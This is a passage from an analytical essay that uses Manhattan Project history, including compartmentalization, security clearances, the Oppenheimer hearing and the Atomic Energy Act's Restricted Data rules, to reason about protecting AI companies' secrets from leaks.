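Secrecy also made people more likely to leave. The District couldn't run publicity campaigns telling workers how important the project was, and its personnel history lists this among the causes of turnover, along with isolation, limited housing and crowded transport. Managers tried exit interviews, attendance contests and appeals to patriotism instead.

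They also needed a constant supply of replacements, which the government helped to find as well as funding the project. When Oak Ridge ran short of labourers in 1943, the federal employment service in six southern states sent applicants to the project's interviewer before they could hear of any other job. By June 1944 the District had the highest recruiting priority in the country. A private company could copy the training and the posters, but it would have to compete with other employers for replacements.

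### The criticality hazard

Keeping workers ignorant was fairly safe at a control panel but much less safe where they handled the enriched uranium. Enough uranium-235 in one place sustains a chain reaction. This takes far less material in water, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much purified material. According to Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*, nobody there had realised that in water perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a reaction and kill the people nearby.

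The problem was discovered by accident. Staff at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, even with instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see what they were doing, although Army policy was to keep the laboratory's information in one place. He saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

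Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where material would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely be kept in one place. Robert Christy's group worked on material in solution, and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy then caught pneumonia, so Feynman took both sets of results to Oak Ridge. He found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack on the other side of the wall.

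Staff could solve the problem simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the liquids and keeping the boxes further apart. But a colonel wanted Feynman to give them the rules without the physics. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood them. He added, on Oppenheimer's instructions, that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and engineers began redesigning plants.

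Accounts differ on how near an accident was. Feynman claimed that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention. Harold Urey, a chemist who had led research on separating uranium, told the Senate in 1945 that staff at Y-12 learned of the problem only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. But J. M. Googin, who had worked at Y-12, said in a 1988 account that Quist also records that the staff already knew about the hazard and had designed their equipment to avoid it. In his account, the visitor only suggested a larger safety margin, and later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

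These accounts are partly compatible. Googin was talking about the equipment, whereas Segrè and Feynman were also worried about the containers people wheeled around and the boxes they stacked. The engineers may well have made their vats safe while the people moving the material didn't know that it mattered where they put it. Feynman's "blown up" is probably an exaggeration, since such an accident would be more likely to kill people nearby with radiation than to destroy a plant. But even in Googin's account, the staff got a larger safety margin only because somebody shared information across compartments.

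### George Koval

A Soviet spy also got his access through safety work. George Koval was born in Iowa, and in 1939 Soviet military intelligence sent him back to the United States under the code name "Delmar". The US Army later drafted him, had him study electrical engineering in New York, and then put him in its Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of technically trained soldiers. He reached Oak Ridge in August 1944, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

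Koval became a health physics officer and monitored radiation throughout the site. He had a top-secret clearance, according to FBI files cited in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*. Arnold Kramish, who served with him, called him one of the very few people with access to the entire programme. The historian Robert Norris thinks the posting was pure luck for the Soviets.

Koval reportedly kept track of Oak Ridge's polonium, a rare element used to start the bomb's chain reaction, and told Moscow how much the site was producing and that it was going to Los Alamos. This account comes from Vladimir Lota, a Russian writer on military intelligence, so it deserves some caution. If it's right, Koval revealed a link between two sites that compartmentalization was supposed to hide, though this was worth less than what Fuchs passed on.

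He was never caught, although FBI agents were asking his former colleagues about him nearly a decade after the war. The public learned his code name only in November 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal. In *He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance*, his biographer, Ann Hagedorn, told The Times of Israel that the project needed his scientific skills, the Soviet Union was then an ally, and his Midwestern upbringing helped him blend in. The project's official history claimed, as the Federation of American Scientists' *atom bomb espionage* notes, that its investigators prevented spies from passing on any substantial amount of information, but Fuchs's spying alone makes that claim untenable.

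Koval's case shows that some jobs are very hard to compartmentalize. Somebody has to check every building for radiation, and that person will learn what is inside. The case is a weak argument against keeping operators ignorant, because an operator would have had far less to send.

### Which jobs can people do without knowing why?

The method worked at Y-12 because people who understood the calutron could reduce its operation to checking a reading and following a rule. The job revealed almost nothing about the project's purpose, and operators didn't need to know the purpose to do the job well.

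The second condition failed in a computing group at Los Alamos, where the Army had assigned technically able young soldiers to process punched cards without telling them what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over and Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the work, they completed nine problems in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. Other changes may also have contributed, because the group had replaced a distracted supervisor with an attentive one and begun running several problems at once. But Feynman credits the soldiers with inventing better procedures and several of the programs, which they could hardly have done without knowing what the numbers meant.

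Dividing up the work also relied on workers knowing little about nuclear physics, and it hid the bomb from the people building the plants much better than from experts. Quist quotes Oppenheimer's testimony that, by late 1944, every physicist in the country knew what Los Alamos was doing. Even a 1943 yearbook on minerals mentioned that physics laboratories were using most of the uranium supply to study its isotopes as a source of energy.

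Some AI work can also be done with little knowledge of the project. An electrician wiring a data centre doesn't need to know which model will run there or how its developers will train it. Data labellers working for a contractor can, for example, mark which of two answers is better without knowing the client or the training method. However, labellers may infer from their instructions which abilities a company wants its model to have, and builders learn about power supplies and layouts that would interest a saboteur. Unlike at Oak Ridge, the general purpose of the work is public, so a company could hide only its particular methods and plans.

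Researchers who develop training methods, by contrast, have to understand the algorithmic secrets because their job is to improve them, much as the Los Alamos physicists had to understand the bomb. A company couldn't withhold the secrets from these researchers, though it could try to keep the group small.

Keeping workers ignorant protects model weights even less. A technician with access to the weights can copy the file without understanding how the model was trained, whereas a calutron operator couldn't have built a calutron from what she knew and had no way to copy the uranium.

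## Security clearances: from wartime checks to the Q clearance

The government investigates people whose jobs require knowing nuclear secrets before it gives them access. The Manhattan Project ran these checks quickly and made exceptions for people it badly needed. After the war, Congress required an investigation of anyone who would see nuclear secrets. By 2021, about 92,000 people held the main US nuclear clearance.

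### Wartime checks

*Memo for SECDEF*, a Cold War memo to the US Secretary of Defense that appeared online in 2020, describes a shallow investigation called a National Agency Check. Officials search federal records for damaging information about a person, and finding none can be enough for a Secret clearance. The search normally reveals nothing about what the person is like. To learn that, investigators need a full background investigation, which includes talking to people who know the applicant.

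The Manhattan Project also had two levels of investigation. It put employees through a routine clearance, then investigated further if the first check raised a concern or produced too little information. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the further investigations typically involved scientists and technicians who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control.

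Even the shallow checks were a huge clerical job. In 1942, according to figures Wellerstein cites, the FBI received 110,000 requests a month for "name checks", or searches of its files for a particular person. The bureau was adding 400,000 file cards a month and turned a Washington sports arena into a temporary filing office. These requests came from the whole war effort. If the Manhattan Project had sent one for each of its roughly 485,000 wartime hires, it would have averaged about 13,000 a month, or an eighth of the FBI's total. The FBI could handle such volumes because searching a card index is quick, but it could not have interviewed the neighbours of half a million people.

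Civilian departments had the same problem and coped with it badly. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) describes how a 1939 law barred from federal jobs anyone who belonged to an organisation that advocated overthrowing the government. The Civil Service Commission, which screened applicants, soon had a backlog. A presidential commission reported in 1947 that the Civil Service Commission had failed to investigate a large percentage of applicants. Agencies had relied almost entirely on new employees signing an oath and an affidavit, which presumably would not have stopped a spy.

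Congress had also given the FBI $100,000 in 1941 to investigate disloyal federal employees. After several thousand complaints, departments dismissed 36 people, and a government committee called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended". Wulf suggests that the number was low because departments were unprepared and officials did not count most Communist-front groups as subversive. Another possible explanation is that there were few disloyal people to find.

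The Manhattan Project's leaders weighed the risk of employing someone against what that person could contribute. Groves said that finishing the bomb quickly was the overriding consideration in every security decision, including clearances. The project therefore relied heavily on catching people after they were hired. Its investigators found about a hundred cases of espionage, but they did not find the spies at Los Alamos until after the war.

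In early 1943 agents discovered that employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco through Communist Party members. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and where possible the Army drafted them into jobs where it could watch them. The following year the FBI found that a Soviet agent had recruited contacts at the Chicago laboratory. One of the people the laboratory dismissed was a reserve officer whom the Army had posted to northern Canada, and he had taken highly classified papers with him. Security officers had the papers seized from his baggage and transferred him to the Pacific, where he would have no chance to pass on what he knew.

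A government at war could send someone it distrusted to the Pacific. A peacetime employer can revoke someone's access but has very little control over where they go after they leave, so it has more reason to be careful about whom it admits.

### The 1946 Act and the Q clearance

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of nuclear work. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, and required a clearance for access to it. The FBI had to investigate the people who would see the data, and SNAC's *Disposition Authorities for Individual Classifications for Headquarters Case Files* confirms that this included employees of contractors and licensees as well as the AEC's own staff and applicants.

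The AEC named its first clearance levels, P, S and Q, after the initials of the Manhattan Project's Personnel Security Questionnaire (Wellerstein, 2021, *How many people have Q Clearance?*). P was for people who needed no access to Restricted Data, S was for frequent visitors to places that held it, and Q, the most sensitive, was for people who needed to see it. In the 1950s the AEC added a more limited L clearance, originally to encourage private investment in nuclear technology.

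Every Q clearance required a full FBI investigation, so it was expensive to give one to people who might not need it. In 1949 Holmes & Narver, an engineering firm building facilities for nuclear tests in the Pacific, tried to save money, and spare the AEC and FBI some work, by requesting only P approvals for men it expected to leave before the site required Q clearances. The construction programme then grew, and in autumn 1950 the firm had to put about 430 men who already had P approvals through the Q process. Each of them had to sign a new questionnaire.

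The firm could also request an emergency Q clearance, which let somebody start work before the FBI finished investigating them. It requested only 13 during the whole operation. The AEC granted them all, and none led to trouble later. So few requests suggest that a project can plan around slow investigations if it knows early enough whom it will need, though 13 cases are too few to show that emergency clearances were safe.

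In April 1952, Congress reduced the FBI's workload by moving routine investigations of contractors' employees to the Civil Service Commission. The FBI still investigated the AEC's own staff, contractor employees in sensitive or vitally important jobs, and cases of possible disloyalty. To divide the work, the AEC first had to study its contractors' operations and sort their jobs by how much sensitive information each one involved.

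The AEC also tried to reduce the number of people who needed clearance. At Los Alamos it shrank the areas where only people with a Q clearance could go unescorted. Because of this change and a check on unnecessary requests, its Santa Fe office processed 3,750 fewer Q clearances. In 1956 the AEC told a contractor at the Pacific test site to cancel older clearances for people the firm had never hired, and any clearance that had gone unused for 120 days. The benefit to secrecy probably outweighed the drawbacks, because each measure also reduced the number of people who could ask for secret information.

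### How officials decide

The process now starts with a long questionnaire about the applicant's life, including past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. *Supplemental Instructions for Completing the SF 86*, a guide for Los Alamos staff, tells applicants to review the form with a clearance specialist, who looks for errors and gaps. The laboratory will wait no more than 15 working days for missing information.

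Investigators then check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. A Q clearance investigation has the same requirements as one for Top Secret, so an applicant with a suitable recent investigation may not need another. *Section 2165 security restrictions*, the current text of the law, allows the nuclear authorities to accept a report from another government agency. The report must cover the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", which is much broader than whether the applicant is a spy.

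Officials judge the report against published criteria. A 1953 executive order on government employees listed security risks including, according to the National Archives' *Classification 140*, "dishonesty, immorality, excessive drunkenness, financial irresponsibility and mental instability". The reasoning is that such people may be careless, or that a foreign agent could bribe or blackmail them. This reasoning left a lot of room for prejudice. Wulf gives a whole chapter to the AEC's policy on hiring homosexuals, and also discusses the agency's difficulty in judging marijuana use as some states reduced their penalties.

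Most applications raise no serious problem. If one does, the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons work, follows a formal procedure that covers contractors' employees as well as its own (Department of Energy, 1994). The person receives a written statement of the concerns and may ask for a hearing, bring a lawyer and call witnesses. Whoever loses can appeal within the department.

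In a list of ten contested clearance cases from the Department of Energy, five ended with a clearance and five without. All ten concerned matters such as drinking, drugs, debts, mental health, honesty or crime, and none concerned allegiance to the United States or ties to a foreign country. All three cases involving alcohol ended in refusal, while all three involving drugs ended in a clearance. Ten cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the list leaves out everyone who gave up without a hearing, but much of the system's effort seems to go into judging whether people are reliable.

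According to Wellerstein, officials reinvestigate people with a Q clearance every five years. They can suspend a clearance as soon as they have serious doubts, without waiting for proof, and it ends when the person's job no longer requires it.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

Officials can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, as they did about J. Robert Oppenheimer. He had only an interim clearance when Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in early 1943. His wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. He had also supported Communist causes and, until spring 1942, had given money for Spanish war relief through party channels.

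Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Pash suggested replacing him, training a deputy who could take over, or telling him that the government knew about his past and assigning him bodyguards who would also watch him. He recommended the last option because he thought Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his reputation. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance on 20 July, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". He later told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for security would have agreed to it.

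That August, Oppenheimer told Pash that someone had been trying to get information from the Berkeley laboratory for the Soviet Union. He refused to name the go-between, his friend Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French, until Groves ordered him to. The National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets, but Oppenheimer's evasions came up again a decade later.

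The AEC took over the wartime clearances in 1947. Its new security director then discovered that the commissioners had never formally voted on Oppenheimer's clearance, according to *Notes for Chapter Ten* of Brotherhood of the Bomb. They reopened the inquiry and let him keep his clearance.

In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, who had run the Manhattan District under Groves, sent him a letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist associations and what he had told security officers about them, but one was that he had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. *Oppenheimer security hearing* quotes Nichols as saying he was "not happy" about including this charge, and that he thought Oppenheimer was loyal despite his record.

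A three-member board heard the case in spring 1954. It agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually able to keep secrets, but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his disregard for security rules, his openness to influence, his lack of candour and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, called the judgment "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country" (quoted in Martin Sherwin's introduction to McMillan's *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2018).

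The commissioners voted 4–1 the same way on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The majority dropped the hydrogen bomb charge and relied on what it called defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations. These grounds closely followed the wording of the law, which required an applicant to satisfy officials about character, associations and loyalty, so passing on loyalty alone wasn't enough. Henry Smyth, author of the Smyth Report, dissented.

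The evidence gave the decision some support. Oppenheimer admitted at the hearing that he had lied to security officers in 1943, and a clearance system depends on people telling such officers the truth. Groves also testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the AEC's then-current standard, as he understood it. But the AEC already knew Oppenheimer had lied when it let him keep his clearance in 1947. By 1954 the government needed him less, and he had made powerful enemies by giving unwelcome advice.

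The process was also unfair. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the evidence that the board read. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

The Oppenheimer case shows a serious risk in extending clearances to another field of science. An official who can withdraw a clearance can remove an expert from the debate without answering the expert's arguments. Hearings and appeals reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, since Oppenheimer lost his clearance after a hearing.

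### Looking for ten spies among 10,000 people

Vetting also has a statistical problem, which is easiest to see with a single test. The AEC experimented with the polygraph, which records signs such as breathing and blood pressure while a person answers questions. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. That is 0.1%, similar to the estimated yearly rate of spying at Los Alamos.

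The agency can set the test to be sensitive, which catches more spies but also accuses more innocent people, or strict, which lowers both numbers. The accuracy rates below are made up for illustration.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spies flagged | 80% | 20% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 10% | 0.5% |
| Spies flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people flagged, out of 9,990 | 999 | 50 |
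| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | 0.8% | 3.8% |

The last row comes from dividing the number of spies flagged by everyone flagged. If *b* is the share of employees who are spies, *s* the share of spies the test catches and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then:

chance that a flagged person is a spy = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

At the sensitive setting, the agency would have to investigate about 126 people for every spy it flagged. If it dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose a tenth of its workforce. At the strict setting, it would flag few innocent people but leave eight spies in place, and each of them could then say they had passed.

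The chance that a flagged employee is a spy doesn't depend on the size of the workforce. An agency with 100,000 employees would flag ten times as many people as one with 10,000 and the same share of spies, but each flagged person would be just as likely to be a spy. If spies are rare, screening is inaccurate at any size, and a larger workforce means more work.

A full clearance is better than a single test because investigators combine several kinds of evidence and can follow up a suspicion. It still can't detect a decision to spy that someone has not yet made, as with Theodore Hall, and investigators can miss an existing record, as with Klaus Fuchs.

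Even very good vetting would not make a large group as safe as a small one. Screening out 80% of future leakers would cut *p* in the leak model by a factor of five. If *p* started at the illustrative 0.1%, 5,000 people would then have about a 5% chance of keeping a secret for three years, which is still poor, though far better than without screening. Making them as safe as 100 unscreened people would take a fiftyfold cut, which means catching 98% of future leakers, and nothing in the wartime record suggests that anyone can do that.

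### Clearances today

Wellerstein obtained the number of Q clearances from the Department of Energy through a freedom of information request. There were 87,113 in April 2018, 90,454 in 2019, 98,103 in 2020 and 92,177 in 2021. He also reports that about 1.25 million people held Top Secret clearances in 2019, up from roughly 850,000 a decade earlier. Reinvestigating 92,177 people every five years would mean about 18,400 investigations a year, in addition to those for new applicants.

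These counts greatly overstate how many people know nuclear secrets. Mark Jensen, who worked at Hanford for 38 years, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that virtually everyone at one reactor there eventually got a Q clearance. He guessed that 95% of them never saw anything classified. His guess covers only one site, but a clearance often lets people work near secrets, and need-to-know rules still limit what everyone with a clearance can see.

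The government has been trying to make clearance vetting faster and more continuous. Automated systems now look for new arrests, financial trouble and other warning signs among cleared people, so officials don't have to wait years for the next full investigation. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most federal background investigations, was using AI to speed them up. An agency official described trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the results to a human.

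The headline's "months to hours" is not the time it takes to get a clearance. Software can compare records in seconds, but an investigator still has to find and interview a former colleague, and an official still has to decide what a bad debt means. Automation also doesn't solve the statistical problem, because a faster system with the same error rates would still flag the 999 innocent people.

### Citizenship

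A 1995 executive order, one of those on which the Department of Energy bases its rules, generally restricts clearances to US citizens. Agencies can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project if there is a compelling reason. They may share only what the United States would release to that person's own country, and investigators must be able to check the person's previous ten years.

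This rule would have made it harder for the Manhattan Project to employ Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the construction of the first reactor in 1942 and became a US citizen only in 1944. It would also have been a poor filter for spies, since Hall, Greenglass, Seborer and Koval were all Americans, and Fuchs came with the approval of an allied government. The rule is defensible because investigators can more easily check a life spent in the United States, and a foreign government may be able to threaten an employee's relatives who still live under it. But AI companies recruit researchers worldwide, and a citizens-only rule could exclude many of the people who develop their most valuable methods.

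### Do large numbers defeat clearances?

The postwar record suggests that a government can clear a large workforce if it is willing to pay and wait. The immediate limit is the number of investigators. If an agency can complete 1,000 investigations a month but receives 1,200 requests, it will have 2,400 unfinished cases after a year, and a new applicant will wait about two and a half months for an investigation to start. The agency can hire more investigators or, as Congress and the AEC did in the 1950s, reserve the deepest investigations for the most sensitive jobs.

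Officials under pressure may keep the clearance requirement but weaken the check behind it, as federal agencies did when they accepted signed oaths from people nobody had investigated. Everyone can then be officially cleared even though the clearances offer little protection.

An AI workforce would not be too big to clear, since 5,000 researchers would add only about 5% to the number of people with Q clearances in 2021. The government wouldn't have to employ them, because it has cleared contractors' staff from the beginning, but it would have to do the investigating. A private company can check references and criminal records, but it can't search the FBI's intelligence files, and it would struggle to persuade a former neighbour to tell its investigators about an applicant's drinking.

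## The Atomic Energy Act: Restricted Data, its penalties and The Progressive

Clearances control the people who work with government secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which first required clearances for nuclear work, also controls the information itself, even when someone with no connection to the government discovers it. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Legal writers have since asked whether the Act already covers some AI models, and whether Congress could pass a similar law for AI research.

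### How Congress defined the secret

In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a narrower bill that would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only related technical information. According to Quist, legislators found it too hard to draw a line between the two. They also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917, the general law against spying, was strong enough, and in early 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. Congress decided instead to control the whole subject because it considered atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science largely inseparable.

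The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), defined Restricted Data as all data about:

- making or using atomic weapons;
- producing fissionable material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium;
- using fissionable material to produce power.

The AEC could release anything it decided was safe to publish. Restricted Data is unrelated to "Restricted", the lowest wartime secrecy grade.

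The definition was extremely broad and had critics from the start. In a 1948 book that Quist quotes, James Newman and Byron Miller compared Congress to a tribe that owns a powerful image of the god of war and is terrified that someone will steal or copy it. The tribe walls the image into a temple and forbids even the attendants to look at all of it.

The Act also made the AEC the owner of all fissionable material in the country and barred anyone from producing it without permission, apart from small amounts in research. A person who learned how to build a bomb therefore still had no lawful way to get the fissionable material for it. Inventors lost their patent rights over anything useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material. They had to report such inventions to the AEC, normally within 60 days, but could apply for payment.

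Congress replaced the law in 1954, when American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The new definition of Restricted Data was almost the same, though it now mentioned the design of weapons as well as their manufacture and use. The more important changes made it easier to release information:

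- The AEC could previously declassify data only if publication would not "adversely affect" national security. Now it could do so if there was no "undue risk", which left more room for judgment.
- The AEC had to keep reviewing what it could release.
- The AEC and the Department of Defense could move data on the military use of weapons into a separate category, later called Formerly Restricted Data. Soldiers could then see it with an ordinary military clearance.

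A year later the AEC began issuing permits that let companies use Restricted Data for civilian purposes. Quist thinks these changes eventually led to the release of a great deal of information, even though Congress had barely altered the definition.

### Secret from birth

One feature that sets Restricted Data apart from other secrets is that it is "born secret". It is secret from the moment it exists because it fits the legal definition, whereas most government information is open until an official classifies it. Officials can remove information from the category but cannot add to it.

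Information can also be Restricted Data even if the government does not own it. If a physicist works out a weapon design at her kitchen table, the design is Restricted Data. Thinking of it is legal, but she could break the law by showing it to somebody. Quist points out that she might not be allowed to keep her own notes, because she has no clearance. The category seems to cover foreign discoveries too, since the 1954 Act has a procedure for removing data about other countries' nuclear programmes from it.

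This system is fast because the law protects information about a dangerous discovery before any official has heard of it. The drawback is that a person outside the government may have no way of knowing that a discovery is secret. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for an Energy Department contractor, said the words "born classified" gave people in his profession "unanswerable authority".

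The Department of Energy has since limited that authority. Under its 1998 rules, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private person has generated, and must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first used this procedure in June 2001, for a privately developed way of enriching uranium with lasers. In practice, private information now needs an official decision before it is classified, even though the Act treats it as secret automatically.

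For decades the government hardly needed to test its powers, because people did what it asked. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on uranium centrifuges when the AEC asked them to.

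Born secrecy addresses a danger that the leak model leaves out, because the model counts only leaks by the *N* people who know a secret. Outsiders can also work it out for themselves. Suppose *M* outsiders are trying, and each has a chance *r* of succeeding and publishing in a given year. Over *t* years:

chance that the secret survives = (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*) × (1 − *r*)^(*Mt*)

With 100 insiders and a *p* of 0.1%, the chance of no leak in a year is about 90%. If 200 outsiders each have a 1% chance of finding and publishing the answer that year, the chance that none of them does is only about 13%, and the secret's overall chance of survival falls to 12%. With 20 outsiders, the overall chance would be 74%. These rates are made up, but the example shows why clearances and compartments can't protect an idea that many capable people are looking for. A born-secret rule is meant to lower *r* by forbidding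 outsiders to publish.

### The penalties

Current penalties depend mainly on what the person intended. The table summarises the offences in the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal laws.

| Offence | Who can commit it | What prosecutors must prove about the person | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on Restricted Data, with intent | Anyone | Intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
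| Passing on Restricted Data, without proof of intent | Anyone | Had reason to believe that the data would be used in one of those ways | Ten years and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Same intent as in the first row | Life in prison |
| Destroying or tampering with Restricted Data used in certain nuclear work | Anyone | Same intent as in the first row | Life in prison |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to someone not authorised to have it | Mainly present and former government staff, soldiers, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knew, or had reason to believe, that the data was restricted and the recipient was not authorised | $12,500 fine |

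The fine-only offence in the U.S. Code is the one that fits an ordinary indiscretion, such as an engineer describing secret work to a friend. The penalty is light compared with a life sentence, but the offence covers former as well as current workers, which matters for a workforce with high turnover. It also covers employees of private contractors, provided the firm has a formal relationship with the state, such as a contract or a licence.

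An engineer who told a journalist the same things could face a much heavier penalty, up to ten years in prison, if prosecutors could show that he had reason to believe a foreign government would benefit. The phrase "advantage to any foreign nation" is broad enough to include allies.

Under the 1946 Act, a court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the jury recommended it and the offender had intended to injure the United States. Someone who intended only to help another country faced at most twenty years. Congress ended the death penalty for these offences in December 1969. A life sentence is now possible with either intention, so the maximum penalty for spying to help an ally has risen.

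Congress has otherwise revisited the penalties only occasionally. In 1999 it increased several of the fines fivefold, but raised the fine for the "reason to believe" offence from $10,000 to $500,000. The next year it changed that fine to $50,000 and backdated the correction, so the $500,000 figure was presumably a mistake.

If officials believe that somebody is about to violate the Act, another section of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction to forbid it. When the danger is publication, an injunction is more useful than a prosecution, because punishing an author doesn't make the information secret again.

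### Why prosecutors seldom use the Act

Congress passed the Act in August 1946, so prosecutors could not use it against Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass or anyone else for what they did at Los Alamos during the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, reports that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data have been rare even since then.

Leaks are difficult to prosecute mainly because a trial can spread the secret further. Prosecutors may have to declassify evidence to use it in court, and charging someone with leaking a document confirms that it is genuine. Security officials therefore often prefer administrative punishments. The same problem kept the Los Alamos spy Theodore Hall from being prosecuted.

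Prosecutors can also choose a different law, because the Atomic Energy Act explicitly leaves other statutes in force. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 and accused of acting as an agent for Israel. He had shared roughly 150 documents, some of which contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. They argue that he plainly violated the Act, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead. One case can't show how prosecutors usually choose, but it suggests that the number of charges under the Act is a poor measure of how often people pass on nuclear secrets.

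Prosecutors also face a time limit. They now have ten years from the offence to bring charges for passing on, acquiring or tampering with Restricted Data. If that limit had applied to wartime spying, it would have been expiring around when the FBI identified Oscar Seborer in the mid-1950s.

Long sentences reduce *p* only if people expect to be caught. For example, a spy with a 5% chance of conviction and a 40-year sentence would face an average of two years in prison, while a 50% chance of a ten-year sentence averages five. Spies at Los Alamos went undetected for years, so a better chance of catching them would probably have done more to stop them than a longer maximum sentence.

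Administrative punishments, such as suspending a clearance, are quicker than prosecution and don't require a public trial. But they work only on people whose jobs require a clearance. Howard Morland, whose article led to the Act's most important court test, didn't need a clearance for his work.

### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

*The Progressive* was a small political magazine in the Midwest. Morland was a freelance writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons. He read public material and interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, then wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* gives the article's length as 3,350 words.

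Before publication, a government delegation met the magazine's editors and lawyers and told them the article contained Restricted Data. Erwin Knoll, one of the editors, replied that he found it incredible that someone with Morland's limited background could so easily uncover what might be the country's most important secret. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, officials offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts, and the magazine refused.

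The government then asked a federal court for an injunction. It accepted that the scientific information was already in the public domain, but argued that Morland had created a secret by combining it. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, quotes the government's claim that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

This argument had a precedent in the Manhattan Project, whose officials broke up plant blueprints on the same theory. If they were right, a person who collects the pieces from libraries could learn something that no single piece reveals. But the argument gives a writer no safe way to proceed. He can check that each of his sources is public and still write an illegal article, and only people with clearances can tell him where he went wrong.

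Experts for both sides agreed that Morland's information was accurate, according to EBSCO, but disagreed about whether it could injure the United States. Government witnesses thought it could help others build a hydrogen bomb. Defence witnesses replied that scientists already knew it and that anybody could find it.

### The judge's decision

The case went to Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Wisconsin. He heard from both sides and issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). Later that month he pleaded with the magazine to censor the article voluntarily, according to the newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. When that failed, he granted a preliminary injunction, to last until a full trial.

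Two Supreme Court decisions made the government's case harder. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press was meant chiefly to prevent "prior restraints", or orders that forbid publication in advance, and it allowed only very narrow exceptions. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), it refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study. Under the test from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

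Warren decided that the hydrogen bomb article met this test and fell within the exceptions in *Near*. He acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*.

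His comparison leaves out how much difference the injunction would make. Let *q*₁ be the chance of a nuclear catastrophe if the magazine publishes, *q*₀ the chance if it doesn't, *H* the harm of the catastrophe and *C* the cost of censorship. An injunction is worthwhile if:

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *H* > *C*

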